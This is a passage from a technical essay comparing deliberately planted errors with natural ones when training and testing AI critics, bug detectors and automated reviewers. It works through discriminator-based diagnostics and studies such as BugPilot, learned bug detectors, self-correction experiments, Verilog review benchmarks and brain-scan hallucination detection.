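|---|---|
| Image of 64 × 64 pixels | 98.9% to 99.8% |
| Outlines only | 91.7% to 99.8% |
| Positions of 68 points on the face | 75.0% to 78.3% |
| Map of facial regions | 67.8% to 76.1% |
| Image of 4 × 4 pixels | 58.1% to 69.3% |
| A single pixel | 52.6% to 57.0% |

The generated faces differed in texture, outline and layout, so correcting the texture would not have been enough. They apparently differed slightly even in average colour. Rafi and colleagues describe accuracies of 50% to 55% as around chance, but they tested on about 28,000 images at a time. With that many images, the standard deviation is about 0.3 points, so even 52.6% is more than eight standard deviations above 50%.

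For planted errors, three levels are easy to construct:

| Level | What the discriminator receives | What high accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The host text with its error | A difference somewhere, possibly in topic or formatting |
| Edit only | The faulty passage | A difference in the wording or kind of error |
| Error type only | A label such as "shared reference" | A different mix of error types |

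If the discriminator is as accurate with only the error-type labels as with the full texts, the mix of error types is enough to explain its accuracy, and better wording alone won't help. If accuracy falls sharply when the discriminator sees only the edit, the giveaway is probably in the surrounding text or in a mismatch between the edit and that text. As before, whoever locates and labels the errors should not know which ones were planted.

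The labels can be too coarse. For example, the label "logic error" would hide that most planted logic errors are inverted conditions. Accuracy can also rise when the discriminator receives less text, because it has less irrelevant material to learn from. The higher accuracy also applies to the full text, since anyone who has the full text could ignore the rest.

### Giveaways with and without evidence

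| Possible giveaway | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The error changes only one token or one fact | Documented in related cases: altered citations usually had one faulty field and natural false ones several |
| Later steps ignore the error | Plausible but undocumented |
| The source model finds the faulty tokens unlikely | Plausible but undocumented |
| A comment admits or defends the mistake | Documented, though not how often it happens |
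| The errors cover too few types | Documented in several collections |

A researcher can check whether later steps ignore an error by looking at the first one that needs the faulty result. If step 3 of a solution gives 14 instead of 12 and step 4 continues with 12, somebody probably changed step 3 afterwards. A model can also lose track of its own result, so the researcher has to compare how often later steps ignore the error in the planted and natural collections.

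To test for unlikely tokens, the researcher gives the source model the original request and the text up to the error, then records the probability the model assigns to the first wrong token. If that probability is 0.001, the model would write the token about once in a thousand attempts at that point. Some natural errors may also begin with an unlikely token, but a collection in which most errors do would look suspicious.

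The evidence about comments as giveaways comes from people who plant bugs. *BuggyMLE* gives its lowest realism grade to bugs with a comment that defends them. Sonwane and colleagues twice tell their bug-planting agent not to write comments that point to the bug.

### Bugs on request and bugs by accident

*BugPilot*, by Sonwane and colleagues, compares planted and semi-natural bugs in detail. The same agent, running Claude Sonnet 4 on a set of 128 Python projects, produced both kinds. It planted some bugs on request (requested bugs) and caused others while adding features (feature bugs). The researchers compared these with bugs from the histories of real projects and with SWE-smith, an earlier synthetic collection.

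A language model derived ten types of bug from summaries of all the collections and assigned each bug to one. SWE-smith had disproportionately many faulty conditions. Most of the requested bugs involved either inconsistent stored state or data that was wrongly shared, copied or changed. The second type includes `[[]] * n`. The feature bugs were spread most evenly across the types and, according to the researchers, resembled the real collections.

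Sonwane and colleagues attribute the narrow range of requested bugs to the agent planting them intentionally. The prompt is at least as likely a cause. It suggests five kinds of bug, such as using the same list or dictionary in several places without copying it, and all five involve shared or unexpectedly changed state. Another prompt might have produced a different mix, so the experiment can't separate the effect of intention from the effect of the prompt.

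On other measures, the feature bugs were further from real ones than the requested bugs were:

| | SWE-bench Verified (real) | R2E-Gym (real) | SWE-smith | Requested bugs | Feature bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the patch | 394 | 353 | 598 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Files changed | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.8% | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |

A discriminator given the patches could probably recognise most feature bugs by length alone, partly because the collections define a patch differently. R2E-Gym creates its bugs by reversing later commits, whereas a feature patch contains the whole new feature, and about half its lines are documentation. The feature bugs might be much harder to recognise for a discriminator given only the faulty function.

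Feature bugs were the hardest for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 to repair. In Sonwane and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o repaired 18.5% of feature bugs and only 13.4% of requested bugs, although they say feature bugs were the hardest for it too.

Some feature bugs may not be bugs, because a failing test shows that the program's behaviour has changed, which is not always a mistake. In one published example, a test fails with a congratulatory message because the colour contrast has improved. The paper lists this example under wrongly copied or shared data.

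To compare the bugs as training data, the researchers first trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,621 successful repairs of R2E-Gym and SWE-smith bugs. They then added about 1,200 repairs from one source and tested the model on the 500 real bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the additional repairs | Real bugs solved, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 49.87% |
| Requested bugs | 49.87% |
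| SWE-smith | 50.53% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.73% |
| Feature bugs | 51.93% |

The advantage of feature bugs over requested ones is about ten bugs out of 500. With a smaller version of the model, the same training on feature bugs gave no improvement (40.40% against 41.13% without it). On the 40 tasks that involve several files, where one might have expected feature bugs to help most, SWE-smith did slightly better. These results are weak evidence that feature bugs make better training data. If they do, the reason could be their types, size or difficulty.

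### Measuring the mix of error types

Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, directly measures a mismatch in error types. He trained a language model on essays by learners of English, with each mistake and its correction tagged. The model then wrote new essays with tagged mistakes, and a program removed the tags. Nguyen compared error types in real and synthetic essays with the same score, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance that Hu and colleagues used for labelled abstracts.

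Most values were below 0.25, and in one of the three collections most were below 0.10. Nguyen calls these values relatively low. TV is always at least as large as this divergence, so a value of 0.25 means a discriminator could reach 62.5% balanced accuracy from the type of a single error. Essays usually contain several errors, so whole essays would be easier to tell apart. Some of the divergence is due to chance, especially at the highest and lowest scores, where there were few essays. Comparing random halves of the real essays would show how much.

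The individual shares are more useful for fixing the generator. In one collection, missing punctuation made up 14% of real errors and 31% of synthetic ones. In the other two, the synthetic essays left out articles and similar words too often. They also generally had fewer errors per 100 words than real essays, which comparing shares doesn't reveal.

The tags are an imperfect measure. Nguyen found that the model sometimes tagged correct phrases, such as "I would prefer staying", as mistakes. In the collection with too much missing punctuation, automatic tools had tagged the real essays, so the model may have learned the tools' biases.

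### Repairing the generator and testing again

Once a diagnosis suggests a cause, the developers change how they plant errors, produce a new collection and train a new discriminator on it. This also tests the diagnosis, because removing the suspected feature should lower the discriminator's accuracy if that feature was responsible. If accuracy stays the same, the feature was either a by-product or one of several features that were each enough to give the planted errors away.

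The retest needs a new discriminator and natural errors that were not used in the diagnosis. Lopez-Paz and Oquab explain that a discriminator trained together with an image generator may overfit to that generator's particular artefacts and become a poor test. They also suggest comparing generated items with both the real items used in training and unseen real items. If planted errors match the natural errors that the developers studied much better than they match new ones, the developers have copied their examples.

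If developers keep using the same discriminator, its accuracy can fall to nearly 50% while a large difference between planted and natural errors remains. Suppose that in 60% of planted errors in arithmetic solutions, but only 10% of natural ones, the later steps don't carry the error forward. Suppose also that editors tend to change numbers to round ones. A discriminator that counts words and numbers can detect the round numbers but can't compare steps, so its accuracy falls to 50% when the editors stop using round numbers. A discriminator that checks the later steps would still be right 75% of the time.

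Discarding every planted error that one discriminator recognises has a similar effect. It leaves the method that produced the errors unchanged, and it may remove a whole type of error that the critic needs to learn.

The number of natural errors is the main constraint. Someone with 600 natural errors could use 300 for diagnosis and keep 300 to train and test the final discriminator. If the final result leads to another change, those 300 are no longer fresh, and the next final test requires new ones.

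### An invented diagnosis of the list bug

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has 600 planted and 600 natural bugs in Python functions, drawn from the same tasks, with one bug per program. It sets aside half of the natural bugs for later. A fine-tuned discriminator separates planted from natural bugs with 72% accuracy on 200 held-out programs.

The team reads the 20 programs with the highest scores. Eleven contain `[[]] * n` or a similar shared reference, and most of those have a comment that describes the lists as separate. One person then labels the type of every bug without knowing its origin.

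| Type of bug | Planted | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reference | 30% | 6% |
| Wrong loop limit | 30% | 30% |
| Misread task | 40% | 64% |

The total variation distance between these distributions is 0.24, so a classifier that sees only the error types can reach at most 62% accuracy. New discriminators score 63% when given only the faulty lines, and also 63% when given whole programs with the comments removed. The comments therefore seem to explain most of the remaining difference. They contradict the code in 52% of planted programs and 10% of natural ones, because the editors changed the code without updating the comments.

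The team plants fewer shared references and more misread tasks, which means rewriting whole functions. It also has a model write new comments for the planted programs from the faulty code, without telling the model that the code is wrong. Deleting the comments from the planted programs would be the quickest repair, but 80% of the natural programs have comments, so a discriminator could label every program without comments "planted" and be right 90% of the time.

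The team trains a new discriminator on new planted bugs and half of the 300 natural bugs it kept back. On 300 test programs, accuracy is 57%, with a 90% confidence interval from about 52% to 62%, so the repair has helped but a difference remains. The new comments are now a giveaway, because nearly every comment in the highest-scoring programs is a complete sentence ending in a full stop, whereas the natural comments are mostly fragments. The team changes the prompt that produces the comments and starts collecting more natural bugs for the next test.

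## Whether critics and reviewers treat planted and natural errors alike

Several studies have tested the same detector or reviewer on both planted and natural errors. The performance gaps they found range from a few percentage points to almost total failure, and differences in how the errors look explain only part of these gaps.

### Bug detectors that failed on real code

The best-known case is *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022), which studied an older generation of bug detectors. These were neural networks that looked for three simple mistakes in Python functions: a wrong variable, a wrong operator, or swapped arguments. Developers had trained such detectors on correct programs with randomly inserted bugs, and reported over 90% accuracy on test programs made the same way. On real software projects, fewer than 10% of the detectors'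 warnings were right.

To find the cause, He and colleagues changed the test in two steps. They first replaced the planted bugs with real ones from project histories. Recall, the share of bugs that the detector flags, fell by 56%, while precision, the share of its flags that are right, fell by only 7%. They then added a large amount of correct code, because bugs are rare in practice, and precision dropped to 3%.

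In a later test with 336 real wrong-variable bugs and 61,539 correct functions, a detector trained on planted bugs had a recall of 35.4% and a precision of 3.4%. These figures imply that it flagged 119 of the faulty functions and about 3,350 of the correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. The low precision came mostly from how rare bugs are. With equal numbers of faulty and correct functions, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of about 87%. Even if the detector had caught all 336 bugs in the realistic test, the same number of false alarms would have kept its precision at only 9%.

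He and colleagues propose training a bug detector in two phases. To detect wrong-variable bugs, it first trains on about 147,000 planted bugs and as many correct functions. It then trains on 626 real bugs among 118,888 correct functions, so it learns both what real bugs look like and how rare they are. A control that uses planted bugs in the second phase separates the two effects.

| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
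|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Planted bugs, then rare planted bugs | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Planted bugs, then rare real bugs | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

Making planted bugs rare in the second phase raised precision but eliminated most of the recall. Using real bugs instead improved both. The planted bugs were still necessary, since a detector trained only on real wrong-variable bugs never flagged anything.

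Some of the improvement on operator bugs may come from learning which mistakes are common. When He and colleagues scanned new projects and read 100 operator warnings, they found 6 bugs, 14 false alarms and 80 code quality issues. Most of the operator warnings were about comparisons, such as using `== None` where Python convention prefers `is None`. The real bugs used in training included many such cases, which an injector that picks operators at random would rarely produce. Of 100 wrong-variable warnings, 50 were bugs and 10 were code quality issues, so precision on new projects was close to the 64.8% in the test.

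### Models that missed a sibling's mistakes

The real bugs in that study were human mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* compares planted errors with natural ones made by language models. The researchers fine-tuned three small open models on step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplications or 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. One version of each model was trained only on correct solutions. The other was also trained on solutions with a planted wrong step, followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. This version was trained to announce and correct the error but not to write it.

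To test the error-trained version, the researchers cut a solution off just after its first error and had the model continue. The model counted as recognising the error if its next step flagged a mistake, and as correcting it if the step after that was right. The planted errors came from the injector. The natural errors came from the version trained only on correct solutions, so they are a closely related model's mistakes and not strictly the tested model's own.

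| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Qwen2.5 recognised most natural errors in multiplication, but the share it corrected fell from 99% for planted errors to 40% for natural ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original mistake. Training on planted errors raised the accuracy of the models' final answers by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, accuracy rose by only about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and not at all for gemma-3.

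The researchers studied the multiplication mistakes of two models and wrote six rules to imitate them, such as adding or dropping a carry. They took 100 faulty solutions from each model, cut each one just before the error, and had the injector propose 10,000 wrong steps. The injector reproduced the model's exact error at least once in 95.3% to 99.0% of cases. They made no such check for Sudoku, so the fall from 94% to 8% could mean that the planted Sudoku errors didn't resemble natural ones.

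Appearing once in 10,000 attempts is also an easy standard to meet. The injector applies one rule, which replaces two neighbouring digits with random ones, to a fifth of additions. A six-digit sum has five pairs of neighbouring digits and 100 possible replacements for each, so any particular mistake confined to one pair has a probability of at least 0.2/(5 × 100), or 0.0004. It therefore has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts, regardless of how often the model makes it.

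The researchers also report how often the injector gave the model's exact error a probability above 15%, which is a stricter measure. This happened in about 70% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 30% for gemma-3. Only the carry rule can give a single wrong number that much probability, so most of Qwen2.5's errors must have been carrying mistakes. The injector matched Qwen2.5's errors better, and Qwen2.5's recognition also dropped less, by 22 points against 63 for gemma-3. This suggests that a closer match reduces the drop, but two models are too few to establish this, and Qwen2.5 is a specialised mathematics model that may just be better at checking sums.

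### The right error at the wrong step

The coverage check measures what the injector would write at a step where the model went wrong. But during training the injector picks steps at random, and the model would get most of them right.

A tenth of all steps might be hard for a model, with all its errors occurring there. The injector could write exactly the same wrong numbers as the model at those steps, giving it perfect coverage, but still place nine-tenths of its planted errors on easy steps. If the model recognises every error at easy steps and 10% of those at hard steps, it will recognise 91% of planted errors and 10% of natural ones.

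The researchers blame this kind of mismatch, arguing that the models learned to correct planted errors but did not generalise to errors that depend on context. Another explanation is that the models could not do the hard steps. A model may check a step by redoing it and comparing answers. This catches errors at easy steps, which the model gets right, but misses them at hard steps, where it repeats the same mistake. More planted errors at hard steps would then be of limited use, because the model still could not do the calculation.

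Qwen2.5's multiplication results support the second explanation. In 38% of cases the model announced a mistake and then failed to write the correct step, which looks more like poor arithmetic than an unfamiliar context. The Sudoku results count against this explanation, because checking a move is much easier than finding one, which is why the researchers chose Sudoku. But half of the planted Sudoku errors were moves in cells that still had other candidates, and these take more checking than moves that break a rule.

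To separate the explanations, the researchers could plant errors at the steps where the sibling went wrong, as they had already done for the coverage check, and measure recognition there. If gemma-3 still recognised about 83% of them, the difficulty of the step could not explain the drop. If recognition fell to about 20%, they could train on planted errors at such steps and see whether recognition recovered. They report that more elaborate ways of choosing positions did not improve correction, which is mild evidence that placement alone was not the problem.

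The gap between a critic's performance on planted and natural errors may depend on the critic as well as the errors. A critic built from the same model that wrote the answers is likely to share that model's weaknesses, so its results on planted errors would overstate how well it checks the model's work. A stronger or unrelated critic might have no gap on the same two sets of errors.

### Twelve reviewers and 42 hardware designs

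*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) kept the task fixed while changing the kind of error. Twelve language models reviewed short modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each time, the model saw a specification and one module, and had to decide, without running the module, whether it was correct. For each of 42 designs, the benchmark has a correct module, a faulty one that a language model wrote while attempting the task, and a mutant made by changing one operator or value in the correct module.

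The 12 models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%), and ten of them missed more natural bugs than mutants. Mahmud gives a p-value below 0.001, but this treats the 504 verdicts as independent, although all 12 models judged the same 42 bugs. If several models missed the same few difficult bugs, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Llama 3.3 70B accounts for 9 of the 28 missed natural bugs and 4 of the 9 missed mutants. After a correction for multiple tests, no single model's accuracy differed significantly between natural bugs and mutants.

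Both comparisons used the same correct modules, and the reviewers wrongly rejected 22.0% of them in one and 20.6% in the other. These rates serve as a control, because any difference between them must come from variation between runs. Individual models can vary considerably. The model o4-mini rejected six of the 42 correct modules in one comparison and three in the other, so a difference of one or two missed bugs for a single model means little.

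Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier because they change one visible token, whereas a model's bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. But the mutants are in the reference modules and the natural bugs are in modules written entirely by a model, so the comparison can't show whether the difference comes from the bugs or from the code around them. Planting the same mutations in correct modules by that model would separate the two effects.

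The result also depended on the type of mutation. Across the full set of 50 mutants, reviewers missed 5.0% of those that swapped the two branches of a conditional expression, about the same rate as for natural bugs, and 0.8% of the others. A benchmark made entirely of swapped branches might have shown almost no gap between planted and natural bugs, but this is uncertain because there were only ten such mutants.

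Reviewers that reject nearly everything may hide part of the gap. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct modules in the main set of 114 designs, so it would flag many faulty modules without finding the fault. Mahmud checked the explanations for the natural and hand-written bugs in that set and found the actual defect identified in 94% of correct "buggy" verdicts. Comparing how often reviewers name the defect in natural bugs and in mutants would be a better test than comparing verdicts.

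The study also shows how faulty labels can create a gap. In six of the original 120 designs, the supposedly buggy module had correct logic and failed its test only because of how the simulator handles delays and starting values. The reviewers accepted these modules in 59 of 72 verdicts. The scoring counted each acceptance as a missed bug, and these made up half of all the misses. Before Mahmud removed the six designs, most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code-writing model.

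### Scientific papers and brain scans

The gap seems much larger for automatic reviewers of scientific papers. Teo and colleagues' reviewing system caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions that concerned a paper's main claims. For withdrawn papers whose authors had explained what was wrong, it raised a similar problem in 26% and the exact problem in 16%. Three other systems also did worse on the withdrawn papers than on the planted contradictions.

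This comparison changes several things at once. The contradictions were in papers from AI conferences, while most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics. The 70% covers only the most severe contradictions, and the systems found fewer of the others. Withdrawal notes can also be too vague to score against. In one case the system flagged the lemma that led to a withdrawal, but the scoring model did not score it as an exact match.

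Unnatural wording may explain part of the gap. Teo and colleagues had raters audit 50 planted contradictions, and 34% were judged not to follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences, while 8% sounded obviously AI-written. They report no ratings of unedited passages, so it is unclear how unusual these figures are. They argue that unnatural wording should only make the benchmark easier, so a system that does badly on it has a real weakness. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that a system with a high score will find real mistakes.

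In medical imaging, much of what a detector learned from planted errors carried over to real ones. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) planted false structures in brain scans that a model had reconstructed from low-quality images, and trained a detector on the results. The detector told flawed scans from sound ones with an AUC of 0.91 for planted structures that contradicted the low-quality image, 0.77 for those consistent with it, and 0.73 for real mistakes by three other reconstruction programs. If most of the real mistakes were also consistent with the low-quality image, the detector did almost as well on them as on similar planted ones. Labelling errors could also explain some of the drop, since two experts who marked false structures in 50 images agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

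Two experts could identify the scans with planted structures only 50.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues take this to confirm that the structures look realistic, but the other scans were ordinary reconstructions, not ones with known errors. The result shows that the experts could hardly see the planted flaws, but not whether those flaws resemble real ones.

The same study shows that testing tools on planted errors can lead to the wrong ranking. Kim and colleagues built three versions of a score for how badly a reconstruction departs from the true scan, each using a different image-recognition network.

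| Network behind the score | AUC on planted errors, average of both kinds | AUC on real mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| MedSAM | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| DINOv3 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The version that did worst on planted errors did best on real ones. A developer choosing by results on planted errors would have picked MedSAM, with ResNet50 a close second.

Belikova and Rykov give a general reason to expect such reversals. They argue that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. Planted benchmarks reflect the procedure that made the errors, and semi-natural ones contain too many of the failures that their conditions provoke. Their survey offers an explanation for these gaps but doesn't measure them, since they don't run any detector across the three origins.

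### What a gap says about distinguishability

None of these studies reports how well a discriminator could separate the planted errors from the natural ones, so their gaps can't be plotted against discriminator accuracy. However, the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of error limits how far a critic's detection rates on them can differ, so a gap of g means that TV is at least g and that some discriminator has a balanced accuracy of at least 50% plus half of g. One such discriminator labels an error "planted" whenever the critic flags it.

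| Comparison | Gap in detection | Minimum accuracy of the best discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 86 points | 93% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 63 points | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 22 points | 61% |
| Hardware reviewers, average | 3.8 points | 52% |

These figures ignore sampling error and count every difference between the texts, including which steps contain the errors. In the second row, gemma-3's responses alone are enough to distinguish planted from natural errors with more than 80% accuracy, even though the injector could reproduce nearly every arithmetic mistake that gemma-3's sibling made.

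The bound gives only the largest possible gap. If a discriminator is right 93% of the time, some critic could have a gap of 86 points, but a particular critic may ignore whatever separates the two collections. A near-chance score doesn't rule out a gap either. For example, a discriminator that reads only the text may be unable to tell that the errors are at steps the critic can't do. One that also receives the critic's probability for each wrong token would be more likely to detect this.

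### Recognisable errors that still train a good critic

A discriminator separates planted errors from natural ones, while a critic separates faulty texts from correct ones. A feature that helps the discriminator identify planted errors therefore misleads the critic only if it also distinguishes those errors from the correct texts in the critic's training data.

Suppose the tool used to plant errors strips the blank lines from every program it saves. A discriminator can then recognise planted errors almost perfectly, because natural failures keep their blank lines. If the correct programs in the training data never went through the tool, the critic can earn its reward by flagging programs without blank lines, which is useless on natural errors. If every correct program has had a sham edit in the same tool, missing blank lines no longer predict a bug and the critic has to learn something else,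 even though the discriminator's accuracy is the same as before.

Planted errors can differ from real ones and still help in training. The bug detectors trained first on planted bugs and then on real ones beat those trained on real bugs alone. CriticGPT also outperformed ChatGPT on natural bugs after training on inserted bugs with a quite different distribution. In *BugPilot*, the bugs that would be easiest to spot by length gave slightly better training results than the others.

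A developer can check whether a critic depends on giveaways. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a detector to find mistranslations from Sinhala, using English sentences they had corrupted with edits such as swapped names or changed numbers. Because they edited only the English, the detector might have learned to spot odd English without comparing it to the Sinhala. When they shuffled or removed the Sinhala sentences, the detector's AUC fell from 0.970 to chance, so it had been using them.

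The equivalent check for code is to pair each program with another program's specification. A critic that still separates planted bugs from correct programs is probably using giveaways. The check works only for errors that depend on the specification, because a function that always crashes is wrong whatever the user asked for. It also shows only what this critic relies on, and another critic trained on the same sentences or programs might still find a giveaway.

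### Similar-looking errors that fail

A critic trained on planted errors can perform poorly even if those errors closely resemble natural ones. The clearest reason is that errors are rare in practice. A discriminator compares planted errors with natural ones, so it would score 50% on perfect imitations regardless of how many correct texts surround them. When most texts are correct, a critic trained on equal numbers of faulty and correct texts could find natural errors as often as planted ones and still raise mostly false alarms, as the bug detector with 9% precision would have.

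Leaving out one type of error can also harm a critic while barely raising the discriminator's accuracy. If a planted collection omits a type that makes up 10% of natural errors and otherwise matches them exactly, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the best discriminator is right 55% of the time. A critic trained on that collection may miss every error of the omitted type. This would lower its overall detection rate by at most 10 percentage points, but the loss could be serious if the omitted errors are security flaws.

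Finally, some planted items may be harmless, and a discriminator can miss this. A critic rewarded for flagging them would learn to reject correct code.

### An experiment to measure the relation

Measuring how well distinguishability predicts transfer would require many collections of planted errors that differ in realism and little else. Python functions are a good setting because tests can confirm the natural errors.

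1. The researcher collects natural errors from one model, checks that each is a real fault, and divides them by task into a part for training discriminators, a part for testing them and a part for testing critics.
2. They make about 12 planted collections from the same model's correct answers. Some use rules, some use contractors and some use models with different prompts. Each has the same number of errors and the same number of sham edits.
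3. They train a discriminator for each collection and record its balanced accuracy on held-out tasks.
4. They train a critic on each collection, always from the same starting model, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
5. They set every critic's threshold so that it flags 5% of correct answers, then measure how many planted and natural errors it finds.

Fixing the false-alarm rate prevents a critic from finding more errors just by flagging more answers. The untrained starting model is the lower reference point, and a critic trained on additional natural errors is the upper one. Correlating discriminator accuracy with the detection of natural errors across collections would then show how closely the two are related.

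Each collection counts as a single data point, however many errors it contains. With 12 collections, a correlation must be at least about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, and with six, about 0.81. Three seeds for each of 12 collections require 36 training runs, so a small critic is more practical, although its results might not hold for a larger one.

Two of the collections should test the explanations directly. One would have a conspicuous formatting habit in both its planted errors and its sham edits. Discriminator accuracy should rise, while the critic's performance on natural errors should stay about the same. In the other, the planted errors would resemble natural ones as closely as possible but appear only in tasks that the critic's starting model can solve. A discriminator that reads only the text might stay fairly close to chance, while the critic would do badly on natural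 errors if ability limits it. If both predictions hold, discriminator accuracy and the critic's performance could be weakly correlated even though both effects are strong, and the researcher would have to analyse the cause of each difference rather than rely on a single accuracy figure.

A collection of planted errors that trains critics badly might still rank them correctly, so its use as a test needs a separate analysis. The researcher would score ten or more existing critics on every planted collection and on the natural errors, then check which collections rank the critics in the same order as the natural errors. The critics should come from several model families, including that of the model that wrote the answers, to show whether critics that share that model's weaknesses rank too high on planted errors.
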